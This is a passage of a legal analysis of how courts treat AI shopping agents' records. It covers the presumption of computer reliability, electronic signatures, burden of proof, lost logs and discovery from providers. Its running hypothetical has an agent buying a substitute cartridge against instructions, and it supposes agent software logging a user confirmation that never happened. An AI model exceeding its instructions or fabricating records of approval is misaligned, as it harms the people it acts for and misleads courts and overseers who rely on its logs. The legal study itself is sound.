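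People disagree about how much the presumption itself contributed. According to *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the website Post Office Scandal, there is no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. The British government has blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, according to DIGIT, and no rule about computers would stop a party from misleading a court. But nobody has to quote a presumption if the judge, the jury and the prosecution already assume that the computer is right. The presumption also makes withholding evidence more effective, since the party that holds the data wins if the data never comes out.

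Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence between January and April 2025 and promised a response "in due course". Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an amendment that Baroness Chakrabarti and others proposed in February 2026. It would have ended the presumption in criminal cases and made prosecutors show that computer evidence was reliable. By the March debate, also on Parallel Parliament, supporters expected the procedure rules to change instead and the presumption to stay. Baroness Kidron, who has campaigned on the issue for years, called this a "quick fix". She asked how anyone harmed by a computer error could argue their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

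The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026, whose text UK Parliament lists under May 8, and the presumption still appears to stand. The ministry's consultation covered only criminal proceedings, but a toner dispute in an English court would be civil. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* records Kidron's earlier attempt to overturn the presumption in both civil and criminal law.

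The consultation also proposed to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not messages or emails that a device merely records. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project that responded, likewise separates the direct output of a computer process from recordings of human action. This distinction would be hard to apply to an AI agent. The manager's typed instruction is a recording. "User confirmed substitute cartridge" looks like one too, but the agent's software may have composed it.

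The presumption has another flaw when applied to such an entry, because it concerns whether the computer was operating correctly. That was at least the right question for Horizon, since a faulty accounting program gives wrong totals. But a language model can run exactly as its developers built it and still write that a user agreed to something the user never saw.

The best argument for keeping some presumption of reliability is that proving every record reliable would be expensive. But CILEX's *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), a response from a body representing legal professionals, expects that courts would soon settle on standard forms of proof and that the burden would ease as lawyers adjusted. A narrower reform might be enough for agents. Courts could presume that a timestamp is accurate, but withdraw the presumption when an entry records what a user said or approved and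 the party relying on the entry controls the software.

### What an electronic signature proves

American law bars courts from rejecting a signature just because it is electronic, but the party relying on the signature must still prove who made it. In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), a California car dealership wanted an employee to arbitrate his claims under an agreement that carried his electronic signature. The employee did not remember signing it, and a manager said he had. But the manager never explained how the employee's name and the date got onto the form, or why only someone with his login could have put them there. The appeals court therefore let the employee pursue his claims in court.

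The toner provider could avoid the dealership's mistake by showing that its software accepts a confirmation only after a fingerprint scan on the manager's phone, instead of just stating that "the manager confirmed."

European law is more specific. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a court cannot refuse an electronic signature as evidence solely because it is electronic. A *qualified* signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. To qualify, the signature must be uniquely linked to the signer and reveal any later change to the document. The signer must also use a certified device and a certificate from a supervised company that has checked their identity.

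Only a human being can make such a signature, so the closed mandate that a shopping agent signs under AP2 cannot carry one. A company can use an electronic *seal* instead. If the seal is qualified, courts presume that the data came from that company and that nobody has changed it. A seal on an open mandate that the provider signs for the manager would therefore prove only that the mandate came from the provider. Courts also presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are correct and that nobody has changed the data it is attached to.

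None of these presumptions covers what the signer understood, which contract law often treats as irrelevant. In the English case *L'Estrange v. Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which excluded the seller's liability. The machine did not work, but she still lost her case because she had signed and nobody had misled her.

This rule works better for a manager who approved "one compatible cartridge, $305" without reading it than for one who signed a broad mandate that the provider had drafted. Zhao and colleagues list what an approver understood among the facts that remain unknown even when every record survives. A judge can still make a finding about that understanding from testimony and what was on the screen, but not from the signature alone.

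### Who has to prove what

Civil courts in the United States usually require proof by a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning that a fact is more likely true than not. English courts use the same standard and call it the balance of probabilities. The judge can therefore find that the manager tapped "yes" without being certain of it.

Unlike an auditor, a court cannot call a claim undecidable. In an English family case, *In re B* (2008), Lord Hoffmann explained that the law treats a disputed fact as having either happened or not. If the judge is left in doubt, the party who had to prove the fact loses. When records are poor, the outcome can therefore depend on who had the burden of proof.

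A party who relies on an agent's authority generally has to prove it. The burden changes with the claim, though, even when the facts are the same:

| Claim | What has to be proved, and by whom | If the judge can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant sues the firm for $305 | The merchant proves actual or apparent authority | The firm doesn't pay |
| The merchant says the firm ratified the order | The merchant proves that the firm knew the main facts and accepted the purchase | The firm has not ratified it |
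| The firm sues the provider for buying the wrong cartridge | The firm proves its instruction and that the agent departed from it | The firm recovers nothing |
| The provider answers that the manager approved the substitute | Probably the provider, because it relies on a later approval | The approval doesn't count |

The last two rows overlap, and lawyers would argue about the boundary between them. The firm would want to prove only that it asked for the usual cartridge and received another, which its message and the invoice show. The provider would then have to prove the approval as a defense. The provider would prefer to make the absence of approval part of the firm's claim, so that the firm had to prove that nobody asked for approval.

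The firm's version seems better. The instruction and the invoice already show that the agent departed from its instruction, and the provider is the one claiming that something that happened afterwards excuses it. If the provider's terms gave the agent a general right to substitute products, the firm's case would be weaker, because the purchase alone would no longer show a breach.

The merchant can avoid much of this by arguing apparent authority, which it may be able to prove from the card and the order alone. The firm could then lose to the merchant without anyone establishing what the manager approved. Payment statutes sometimes move the burden of proof to a bank, but the provider is not the firm's bank.

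### When the provider's log is missing

Suppose the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, and the entry for the toner order is gone by the time the firm sues. The manager can still testify that nobody asked them. That testimony is evidence, and a judge who finds the manager credible may need nothing else. The provider can respond with evidence of how its software normally works, but an employee who was not involved in this order cannot testify about it from memory.

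Federal courts penalize the loss of electronic records under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A judge would consider several questions about the toner log.

1. *Should the provider have kept the log for a lawsuit?* The duty starts when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. Routine deletion before any complaint breaks no such duty. A one-line complaint about $305 may not be enough to start it, but a letter that threatens to sue and asks the provider to keep the records of the order probably is.
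2. *Did the provider take reasonable steps?* Letting automatic deletion continue after that letter would be hard to defend.
3. *Can anything replace the log?* The manager's phone may hold the chat, or the company that supplied the model may have kept a copy of the exchange. If so, the rule imposes no penalty.
4. *Did the loss harm the firm's case?* If it did, the judge can order measures to cure the harm, but nothing greater than necessary. The judge might let the jury hear about the deletion, or stop the provider from claiming that the log contained a confirmation.
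5. *Did the provider intend to deprive the firm of the evidence?* Only then can the judge presume that the log was unfavorable to the provider, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against it.

Even gross carelessness does not satisfy the last condition, although some state courts will draw an unfavorable inference from it. Intent can be easier to find when a company knows what its settings do. In an antitrust case about Google's app store, employees' internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless someone turned history on, and Google left that choice to each employee even after its duty to preserve evidence had begun. In 2023 the judge found that Google had intended to keep evidence from the other side, and later told the jury it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google.

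Rule 37(e) has a large gap for AI agents because it covers only records that a party had and lost. It doesn't apply when a provider's software never stored the manager's replies. A provider could therefore be better off with a badly designed log than with a good one it mishandled, unless another law requires the missing record or the judge holds its absence against the provider. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did something like the latter when Air Canada produced no evidence about its fares.

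Rule 37(e) also applies only to parties to the lawsuit. If the merchant sues the firm and nobody sues the provider, the judge cannot use the rule to punish the provider for deleting the log. The merchant might even blame the firm for the loss, because a party must preserve records under its control, and some courts include records that it has a right to demand from another company. A firm that could have downloaded its agent's history but let it expire might have to explain why.

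### Getting the log from a provider

A firm that sues the provider can request the log in *discovery*, the stage when each side must hand over relevant records. If the provider is not a party, the firm or the merchant can send it a subpoena under Rule 45. The provider may object, and the court must protect it from undue burden.

Cost is an obvious objection in a small case. Federal discovery must be proportionate to the dispute, and the factors include the amount at stake and how easily each side can get the information. If finding one order takes an engineer a day, a judge may well refuse to require it in a dispute over $305. Small-claims courts allow little or no discovery, although many let a party subpoena documents. An arbitrator can summon an outsider to bring documents to a hearing, but several federal appeals courts have held that the arbitrator cannot order the outsider to hand them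 over beforehand.

The provider may also argue that its log would reveal trade secrets, such as its hidden instructions or how it ranks sellers. According to testimony for a January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a company such as OpenAI could face demands for training materials and source code whenever someone offered its model's output as evidence. Such demands would be out of proportion to most disputes over a purchase. The manager needs the conversation, the offers the agent found, and any rule about substitutes or commissions that applied that day. A judge can limit the request to those records and, if necessary, let only the lawyers and their experts see the ranking rules.

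Privacy is a more serious objection when the merchant asks for the log. The agent may have searched the office mailbox to find out what "usual" meant, so its log could contain salaries, medical notes or the price the firm is willing to pay. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, generally bars companies that carry or store communications for the public from giving the contents of those communications to private litigants, even under a subpoena. It is unclear how far this law covers an AI agent's provider. The user can consent to disclosure, so a merchant would do better to ask the court to order the firm to retrieve the relevant messages itself.

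A court has already ordered a provider to keep and disclose conversations on a much larger scale. In May 2025, a judge in the news publishers' copyright suits against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September, but the court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing those details protects strangers whose chats happen to be in a sample, but it helps less in the toner case, where everyone already knows whose conversation it is. The court would therefore have to limit which parts the merchant sees.

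Some users can get records without suing. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and the company normally has a month to answer. The manager could use this right to request their own messages and the confirmation attributed to them, though the provider may withhold details that would expose other people's data or its own trade secrets. The firm could not use it, because the right belongs to individuals. The merchant has no similar right to see what the manager told the agent.

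A contract can give the firm better access than any of these procedures by letting it export its agent's full history. The manager could then download the toner conversation on the morning the invoice arrives, 29 days before the provider deletes it.
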